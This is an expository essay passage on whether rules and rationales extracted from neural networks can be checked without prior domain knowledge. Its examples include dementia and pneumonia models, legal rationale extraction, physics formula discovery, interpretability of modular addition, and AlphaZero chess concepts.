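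The second problem's rule is "exactly two of these six conditions". Networks that started from 7 of the 15 corrupted theories failed to learn even their training cases, and swapping a single required condition was enough to cause this failure. A network that started from random weights learned the same problem reliably when given 47% of the cases, so starting from any of those seven theories was worse than starting without one.

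Those failures at least showed up as errors in training. A wrong theory is more dangerous where the data cannot correct it. If someone had built a benefit network from a theory with a pensionable age of 45, Bench-Capon's first training set would have contained only one or two claimants who failed on age alone, so training would have done little to correct the limit. The extracted rule would then have matched the theory, and a reviewer who trusted the theory would have approved the rule.

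Agreement with the starting theory is weak evidence that a rule is right, because the network started out agreeing. A change is more informative, because training on the data had to move the weights away from their starting values to produce it. The best evidence comes from parts of the network that the theory did not set up. The splice-junction theory lacked some of the terms it needed, so Towell and colleagues added five unnamed units, each connected to a window of 20 bases, with starting weights close to zero. About two-thirds of the conditions in the rules extracted from these units reappeared in at least seven of ten training runs, though some repetition was likely because the runs shared most of their data. Towell and colleagues thought the rules seemed to identify biologically significant structures but did not report asking a biologist.

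### Which rules doctors will use

Most domains have no theory complete enough to build a network from, so researchers usually show the rules to specialists instead. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, did this with rules for detecting early dementia. The rules came from FOCL, a program that learns directly from patient records without a network, so the study concerns what makes a rule acceptable, not whether it describes a network.

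The records contained answers to two standard memory and orientation tests, along with each patient's age, sex and years of education. Doctors normally add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold, so every error counts towards impairment. Some of FOCL's rules instead counted errors towards a normal classification. One classed patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street.

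Pazzani and colleagues then specified which way each answer should count and prevented the program from using any condition that went the other way. The first three rows of the table are averages over 50 trials. For the last two rows, each neurologist rated 16 rule lists made without these constraints and 16 made with them.

| | Without the constraints | With the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 90.7% |
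| Conditions in a rule list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Conditions that point the wrong way | 2.13 | 0 |
| Neurologist 1's willingness to use it (0 to 10) | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist 2's willingness to use it (0 to 10) | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Nearly half the conditions in an unconstrained list contradicted medical knowledge, and removing them did not reduce accuracy. When the team reversed all the constraints, accuracy fell to 88.1%, which suggests that the doctors' knowledge contained real information about the patients.

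Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why a program picks conditions that point the wrong way. By the time it adds the last conditions to a rule, few patients remain, and a coincidence among them can look like a pattern. Several conditions also often fit the data equally well, and the program picks one arbitrarily. In an earlier study, Murphy and Pazzani searched for every decision tree consistent with a set of 20 training examples and found more than 25,000. Knowledge of the subject can be used to choose between descriptions that fit the data equally well.

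The neurologists' ratings depended more on the number of violations than on the length of the rules, which had almost no effect on the second neurologist's ratings. This casts doubt on the common practice of measuring comprehensibility by counting conditions. But only two neurologists took part, and the first had worked with the project for about a year and knew its aim. The second did not know the aim and showed the same preference, but gave even the improved rules an average of 2.38 out of 10. A follow-up, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second medical problem and again found that experts were on average more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate.

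A rule can obey the constraints and still be unsound. One of the improved lists classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, whatever their answers. More education does lower the likelihood of impairment, so the rule is right to count it as evidence against impairment, but it would classify a professor who couldn't remember the date or an address as normal.

Researchers have also tried to turn agreement with specialists into a score. Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, propose judging classifiers on accuracy, comprehensibility and *justifiability*, the extent to which a model agrees with existing domain knowledge, and introduce a metric for the last of these. A deliberately simple score shows what such a number can detect. Let $t$ be the number of conditions whose proper direction is known, and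 $v$ the number that point the wrong way:

$$J = 1 - \frac{v}{t}$$

If we treat every condition in the dementia rules as having a known direction, the unconstrained lists score about 0.54 and the constrained ones score 1. The rule about 17 years of education also scores 1. Both of the lender's main rules score 1 too, since owning a home and being free of debt are each plausible signs of a good borrower. Wrong conditions lower this score, but missing conditions don't affect it.

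The loan example also shows a conflict between justifiability and fidelity. If a program extracts rules from a network and keeps only those that agree with the specialists, it will hide the faults that a reviewer is looking for. Constraints like Pazzani's are safe when the rules will make the decisions, but when the network will make them, the constraints belong in the network's training. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) does this for models that predict outcomes for prostate cancer. Such a model may predict that survival does not fall steadily as the cancer stage rises, other things being equal. The study surveyed clinicians and built their answers into the model as constraints.

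### The asthma rule

Medical knowledge and accuracy were aligned in the dementia study, but they conflicted in a well-known pneumonia project from the 1990s. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues published a comparison of methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, which could help hospitals decide whom to admit and whom to treat at home. Caruana and colleagues described the project again in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Neural networks were the most accurate. Given one patient who died and one who survived, they ranked the one who died as the higher risk about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs.

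A different program, which learned readable rules from the same kind of records, produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than those without it. This was true of the records because of how the patients were treated. Doctors knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care, which greatly reduced their risk of dying.

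Following the rule could have killed people. Suppose that 10% of patients without asthma die, and that 15% of asthma patients would die with ordinary treatment but only 5% die with intensive care. The records would then show asthma patients dying at half the usual rate. A hospital that used the prediction to send low-risk patients home would deprive asthma patients of the intensive care that lowered their risk, and their death rate would rise towards 15% or higher.

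Nobody had extracted this rule from a neural network, but it counted against the networks because they had learned from the same patients and had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have tested this by switching the asthma input on and off and comparing the predicted risks. They worried more about similar patterns that no readable rule had revealed, so they preferred logistic regression, which doctors could inspect. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that shows the effect of each input as a separate curve. It also learned the asthma pattern, but doctors could see it and correct it.

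New cases can expose a rule that fits the original data by chance, but new records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma rule, because doctors there were still sending asthma patients to intensive care. A corrected model would even have scored worse on an ordinary accuracy test. Knowledge of how the records came about exposed the error, and this is by far the strongest support in medicine for Bench-Capon's conclusion. A doctor or nurse who knew where asthma patients went after admission could have supplied that knowledge without a theory of pneumonia.

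### Lawyers and the passages a model relied on

For models that read text, researchers usually extract passages instead of rules. A program marks the words in a case description that supposedly led the model to its answer. Researchers call these passages "rationales", though they don't state conditions or show how the facts combine. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal tested two such programs on a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation.

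They scored the passages in two ways. Let $p(x)$ be the model's confidence in its answer given the full text, $p(R)$ its confidence given only the marked passages, and $p(x \setminus R)$ its confidence given everything else:

$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max(0,\; p(x) - p(R))$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \max(0,\; p(x) - p(x \setminus R))$$

Both scores are then adjusted by comparison with a blank text. Suppose the model is 90% confident given the full text, 80% given the passages, 60% given the rest and 50% given nothing. Sufficiency is 0.9 for the passages and 0.6 for the blank text, which is 0.4 short of a perfect score. The passages make up 0.3 of that 0.4, so the adjusted sufficiency is 0.75. Comprehensiveness is 0.3, and dividing it by the same 0.4 also gives 0.75.

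One legal expert then marked passages in ten cases by hand. A second expert, who saw only these passages, judged whether each set supported a finding of violation and whether it was enough to establish one.

| | Random words | MaRC | ISR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Adjusted comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Model's F1 score from the passages alone (full text: 0.77) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
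| Cases where the expert rejected the passages on both counts | not judged | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The F1 score combines missed violations and false alarms, and guessing would give about 0.5 here. The second expert complained mainly that the passages made no sense. Many were scraps such as "stated that, based", stray dates, or clauses cut off just before the important word. The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which contained fewer words in total than MaRC's passages.

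Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from those of legal experts, despite strong scores. The experiment clearly shows that the passages are poor explanations, but not as clearly that they are the model's reasons. MaRC searches for passages that are sufficient and comprehensive, so it is bound to score well on those two measures. ISR chooses the passages whose removal most changes the prediction. It scores well on comprehensiveness, but its sufficiency is barely better than that of random words. Both methods did worse on F1, since the model lost most of its advantage over guessing when given only the passages. Some of the broken phrasing also arises because the team set ISR to return short, unbroken strings of words regardless of sentence boundaries.

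The lawyer may therefore have rejected a bad extraction, and the basis for the model's output remains unknown. The model could be relying on whole paragraphs that the programs split up, or on dates and case numbers that no lawyer would accept as reasons, and no one can tell which by reading the fragments.

Legal knowledge mattered more earlier, when the team prepared the data. An older collection that other researchers had used to train such models recorded 5,263 cases without a violation, but only 1,143 of these were real examples. Most of the others were applications that the Court had declared inadmissible without deciding whether there was a violation. A model trained on those labels would partly have learned what makes an application inadmissible. A lawyer might then have found the reasons extracted from it absurd, even if training and extraction had worked perfectly.

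The team also asked three language models to stand in for the second expert, which would make such studies cheaper. The highest agreement with the expert, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The three models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones, so this result is weak evidence of what a language model could do now. A sample of 30 documents is also too small to establish the reliability of any judge, human or model.

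### Experts who disagree with each other

All these comparisons treat the expert's opinion as the standard. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) tested that standard in *From Dissonance to Insights* by asking two specialists in human rights law to mark the relevant words in the same 40 cases. Many applicants had complained under several articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, so the specialists marked each case separately for each article, which gave 76 comparisons.

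Their average kappa was only 0.24. The highest value was 0.56, and in three comparisons they agreed less often than expected by chance. In descriptions of about 2,760 words, one marked 485 words on average and the other 373.

Some of the disagreement came from the task. Agreement averaged only 0.09 on complaints that the Court's database had omitted, mostly secondary ones, against 0.28 on the rest. It was also lower for Article 6, the right to a fair trial. That article has many parts, and the experts didn't know which one the applicant had invoked, so they could reasonably mark different facts. Longer descriptions also reduced agreement. More precise instructions might therefore increase agreement, though Xu and colleagues note that the Convention's drafters deliberately used abstract terms, which leave room for more than one reasonable interpretation.

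Xu and colleagues report that the experts' markings agreed more when they predicted different outcomes. One explanation the experts gave was that they had picked the same facts but interpreted them differently. The finding is uncertain, because the paper's description of its coding implies the opposite, that agreement was higher when the predictions matched. Still, the explanation points to a limit of marked passages, which don't show how an expert interpreted the facts. Two lawyers could highlight the same sentence about a delayed trial, one because the delay was excessive and the other because it was justified, whereas an extracted rule would have to specify which reason applied.

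Xu and colleagues then compared six models with each expert. The average kappa was about 0.12 with the first expert and 0.09 with the second. Models that also received the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better, but their agreement with the experts hardly changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models "might be right for the wrong reasons".

The low scores may also have other causes. The two experts agreed so little that a model that marked exactly what the first expert marked would have a kappa of only 0.24 with the second. Experts also mark passages, while the method scores individual words and keeps those above a cut-off. Suppose an expert marks a passage of 100 words in a text of 1,000, and the method marks 30 words, all inside that passage. Kappa is then 0.44. If a stricter cut-off leaves only 10 words, still all inside the passage, kappa falls to 0.17. A model could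 therefore rely on exactly the passage the lawyer chose and still score little better than the models in this study.

### Finding the source of a disagreement

When a specialist rejects an extracted rule, the fault can lie in at least four places, and each calls for different evidence:

| Where the fault lies | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The extraction | The network relies on a whole paragraph, but the program returns scraps of it | Change what the rule names, run the network again and see whether its answer changes as the rule predicts |
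| The network | It accepts claimants who are too young for a pension | Cases with agreed answers in which only the disputed condition matters |
| The records | Asthma patients received better care; inadmissible applications counted as "no violation" | An account of how the outcomes and labels came about |
| The experts | A biological hypothesis, or one lawyer's reading of an article, is mistaken | Separate opinions from several experts, and new cases that their opinions would decide differently |

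It makes sense to check first whether the extracted rules match the network, since this requires only the network and little effort. If a rule misrepresents the network, asking a specialist to judge it wastes their time and provides no evidence about the network. Neither legal study established this first, so it is uncertain whether the lawyers disagreed with the network's reasons or with rules that misrepresented them.

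Approval of a rule needs the same scrutiny, because an inaccurate extraction can produce a sound rule, like the lender's debt rule, from a faulty network. A specialist may also not notice that a rule is missing a condition.

Experts' error rates limit what a single review can show. Suppose two specialists judge each rule right or wrong and disagree on 30% of the rules. If every rule has a correct verdict, one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 15%. It may be higher, since they can also both be wrong about the same rule. A reviewer working alone would then reject some sound rules and approve some unsound ones, and the review would not show which.

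In law, an extracted rule may not always be clearly right or wrong. When two competent lawyers read the same article differently and no court has settled the point, a network can match one of them and not the other without being wrong. Bench-Capon's fictional benefit had six fixed conditions, so there was one correct answer to whether a network's rationale was sound. For an unsettled article of the Convention, a reviewer has to specify which reading the network should follow before anyone can judge whether it does.

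## Checks that do not start from domain knowledge

Sometimes nobody can judge an extracted rule from existing knowledge, because experts disagree or the rule concerns something new. Bench-Capon concluded in 1993 that one can judge a network's rationale only with independent knowledge of the domain. If that means someone must already be able to state the right conditions, one check that works when nobody can state them would refute the claim. Researchers have tried rules on new observations, changed a network's internals to see whether a rule predicts the effect, and tested whether people improve at a task after being taught what a network has learned.

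### New observations

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues extracted formulas from graph networks. A graph network treats a system as a set of objects and computes a message, a list of numbers, for each pair. It then adds up the messages that reach each object and uses the total to make a prediction about that object. The team trained the network to use as few numbers as possible in each message, and a search program then looked for short formulas that reproduced each calculation. On simulated springs and charged particles, the messages closely tracked the true forces, and many of the formulas matched the known laws. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a follow-up recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of solar-system trajectories.

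In those cases the researchers knew the answer. They didn't know it for dark matter, which gathers in clumps called halos. From a simulation with 215,854 halos, they extracted a formula for $\delta_i$, the amount by which the density around halo $i$ exceeds the average:

$$\delta_i \approx C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, r_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

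Here $M$ is a halo's mass, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos, and the $C$s are fitted constants. Heavier and closer neighbours count for more. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

To test the formula on unfamiliar data, the team removed the densest fifth of the halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a new formula. It had the same form as the first.

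| Average error | Halos used in training | Densest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

This counts heavily against the strict reading of "only". Nobody could have stated the right formula beforehand, yet the test on dense halos could have shown that this one was wrong. But the test supports the formula as a description of the halos, not of the network. The formula's and the network's average errors on dense halos differ by 0.053, so their predictions must differ by at least that much on average. The halos are also simulated, so the test can't show that the formula holds in the real universe.

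The outcome of such a test depends on which data the researchers hold out. *Rational ANOVA Networks* (2026) gives an example from particle physics, where the chance of an interaction peaks sharply at a certain energy. One type of network produced a formula based on a bell curve, but the true curve falls off much more slowly. If we give both curves the same height and the same width at half height, they compare as follows:

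| Distance from the peak, in half-widths | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shape, $1/(1+x^2)$ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Bell curve, $2^{-x^2}$ | 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

New measurements near the peak would seem to confirm the bell curve, while a single good measurement three half-widths from the peak would show that the curve is too low there by a factor of 50. A physicist would know to measure that far out, but someone without that knowledge could still find the error by measuring over a wide range.

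Researchers can also use new data to test formulas that are too long for a specialist to review, by comparing their predictions with reference values. Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026), in *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, extracted formulas that predict how strongly molecules stick to metal surfaces. Their most accurate formula had 1,912 coefficients and other terms, with a typical error of 0.23 electronvolts on test data. A version with 801 terms had an error of 0.27. Yao and colleagues shortened the formulas further to look for physical relationships, which they present as hypotheses still to be tested.

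### Medical associations at other hospitals

The largest recent test of this kind is *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which started with large networks that turn abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results into lists of numbers. Another network, a sparse autoencoder, re-expressed those numbers as 4,285 features, of which only a few are active for any patient. The team compared each feature with 141 diseases that patients developed one to four years after their scan. Of the 604,185 feature-disease pairs, 4,463 passed a very strict statistical threshold.

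The team then tested these associations in other patients without changing them. In a separate internal group of 3,667 people, 69.3% replicated, as did 74.3% at a second site with 17,224 patients and 54.7% of those the team could test at a third site in another state. One feature, which corresponds to cirrhosis of the liver, predicted liver cancer in all four groups. The odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase was about 2.5 in the first two groups and about 1.7 in the other two.

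Holland and colleagues also compared the features with existing medical knowledge. An AI agent read 342,647 papers and reproduced 411 published markers in the same data. For each disease, the team chose the ten features and ten published markers that did best at the first site, then tested them on the other patients. The features' associations held up 64.8% of the time, against 41.2% for the published markers. Some of that gap may be due to how well the agent turned published findings into measurements. Still, a reviewer who accepted only markers from the literature would have rejected many associations that held up in new patients.

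The percentages overstate the number of separate confirmations because the associations overlap. The cirrhosis feature alone accounts for 39 associations. An association can also replicate because it reflects how hospitals work rather than the disease itself. Some features detected tubes and drains, which could predict illness at any hospital because doctors put them in sick patients. Holland and colleagues adjusted for such confounders, but choosing which ones to adjust for required medical knowledge. Their test also doesn't show that any network relies on these features to make a diagnosis.

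Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* analyses a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The features most responsible for the model's predictions tracked the length of the fragments, although the analysts had expected it to rely on methylation, a chemical marking on DNA that earlier research had linked to the disease. They then built a simple classifier from length alone and tested it on 25 people from another study. Given one person with the disease and one without, it ranked the patient higher 78% of the time, compared with 55% for a methylation classifier.

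An expert judging by the literature would have preferred methylation, so this could become an example of new data correcting domain knowledge. It isn't one yet, because with only 25 people the 95% confidence intervals overlap (56% to 95% for fragment length, 29% to 79% for methylation). Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

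### Changing the inside of the network

New observations test whether a rule holds in the world. Researchers can test whether it also describes the network's own computation by changing that computation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* with a small transformer trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and learned to answer nearly all the rest correctly.

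Nanda and colleagues found that it places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. To choose an answer to $a+b$, it gives every candidate $c$ a score that is approximately

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are weights. Each of the five waves peaks at the correct answer. One wave is not enough, because other answers come too close. For 55 + 71, the wave with $k=14$ gives the correct answer, 13, a value of 1 and the wrong answer 21 a value of 0.998. But the wave with $k=35$ gives 21 a value of −0.99. With equal weights, the five waves add up to 5 for 13 and only about 1.4 for 21.

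The team then altered the network and measured its *loss*, an error score that also penalises low confidence in correct answers. Giving all 113 numbers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas built from these waves | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything except the five waves from the output scores | 0.00000007 |
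| Remove from the hidden layer only the ten directions that carry the waves | 5.27 |

The network works slightly better with only the five waves and fails completely without them. This test gives much stronger evidence about a rationale than a fidelity score does, because it checks the steps as well as the answers. Knowing how to add would not have revealed those steps. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Zhong and colleagues showing that transformers solve this task with either of two algorithms, called "Clock" and "Pizza".

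Interventions of this kind do not show whether a rationale is sound. We know that it is in modular addition because we know what the sum should be and can prove that the waves peak there. By contrast, *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports that circuits found in models of gene activity reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others, and concludes that such research interprets "the *model*, not the *world*".

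Interventions can also mislead researchers about the network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that when researchers switch off part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate, so a small effect doesn't prove the part was unimportant. A large effect shows the part matters but not what it does. They draw a parallel with zebra finches, which stop singing normally when researchers briefly silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it.

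For language models, this approach hasn't yet produced anything as complete as the modular addition result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats small networks of that kind as the setting where researchers have most fully tracked how a mechanism forms. *SymTorch* (2026) fits formulas to arithmetic that a language model has learned and also replaces some transformer layers with formulas. These are narrow tasks or single components, whereas a rule for how a language model classifies text as harmful would involve many more parts. Hu and colleagues also note that there is no unique way to divide a model's activity into features.

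### Proofs that use the extracted algorithm

A good account of how a network works should make it easier to prove things about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so with 10, 20, 30 and 31, about 77% of the attention goes to 31 and nearly all the rest to 30.

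The team proved minimum accuracies with and without this account. The table gives averages over all 151 transformers.

| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the network's main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the account to skip further checks | 2 million | 70.2% |

The short proofs lose accuracy because they must assume the worst case for everything the account leaves unexplained. Each unexplained part is small and looks like noise, but the worst cases add up. The gap between 70.2% and 99.9% therefore roughly indicates how much the account leaves out, even for such a simple task. These proofs also require the correct answer to every input, so they need more domain knowledge than the interventions do.

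### Teaching grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for ideas that human players lack. They searched for simple patterns of activation that were stronger along the moves AlphaZero preferred than along worse alternatives. They kept a pattern only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped patterns that fitted human games just as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

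Four of the world's top grandmasters then each solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but the changes varied so much between concepts that it must be at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors from zero. It is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the standard error were 0.12.

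Some of the ideas went against what chess players are taught. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead. An expert who judged these ideas by established principles might well have rejected them.

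What the grandmasters learned is less clear. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, much as fidelity does. There was no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may simply have started looking for stranger moves. The team did include such a comparison when teaching the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from the concept puzzles than from random positions.

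The method also doesn't put the concepts into words, so there is no written rule to check. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), tested whether such patterns can affect AlphaZero's play. Strengthening a pattern inside the network helped it solve puzzles on the matching theme. But humans already knew those themes, so this result supports the method more than the new concepts.

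### Knowing the answer and recognising a failure

In Bench-Capon's defence, all these checks drew on some understanding of the subject. Cranmer and colleagues chose to hold out the dense halos, and they built their network around pairs of objects because physical interactions often occur between pairs. Goodfire's analysts chose length measurements partly because of what biologists know about how cells package DNA. *MorphingNet* (2026) even proposes that a discovered formula should be consistent with established theory as well as accurate.

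But recognising a failure takes much less knowledge than knowing the answer beforehand. Nobody needed the right halo formula to see which predictions were closer to the measured densities. Suppose a tester knows none of the fictional welfare benefit's six conditions but can send invented claims to the benefit office and learn whether it would pay. The tester can then take one eligible claimant, change each of the 64 inputs in turn, and compare the office's answers with the network's.

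Switching the patient from in-patient to out-patient, or the reverse, always makes the claimant ineligible, because the distance no longer meets the rule. A network that ignores patient type would still grant the benefit, so these 64 claims are certain to expose the fault. Trying a few different ages would expose a network that ignores age. The office's answers would also show that ignoring the noise inputs is correct, which Bench-Capon's plots could not show.

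The office knows the conditions, so the tester still relies on someone else's domain knowledge. In a laboratory, an experiment can take the office's place. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* describes a study that tested 39,312 compounds and used graph networks to predict the effects of about 12 million more. According to *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, Wong and colleagues extracted the chemical substructures behind such predictions, without anyone having to know beforehand which substructures kill bacteria. This led to a new class of antibiotics that worked in infected mice.

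A successful experiment doesn't necessarily confirm the network's rationale. *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* discusses halicin, an antibiotic that a network identified with little explanation of why it should work. Halicin cured infections in mice, which confirmed the prediction but not the reasons for it. A rationale based on a substructure is easier to test, because chemists can make similar compounds with and without the substructure and use them much like a targeted test set.

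Such experiments are not always possible. No hospital could ethically withhold intensive care from pneumonia patients with asthma to test the rule that asthma protects them.

In law there may be no outcome to observe apart from the reasons the law accepts. A researcher can compare a rule about tribunal decisions with next year's decisions, but this only tests whether the rule predicts what tribunals do. If tribunals habitually misread a statute, their new decisions will match a rule that contains the same mistake. An appeal court may correct them, but its judges also decide by asking which reasons the law accepts. Bench-Capon's word "only" is therefore much easier to defend for legal decisions, which he was writing about, than for dark matter or antibiotics.
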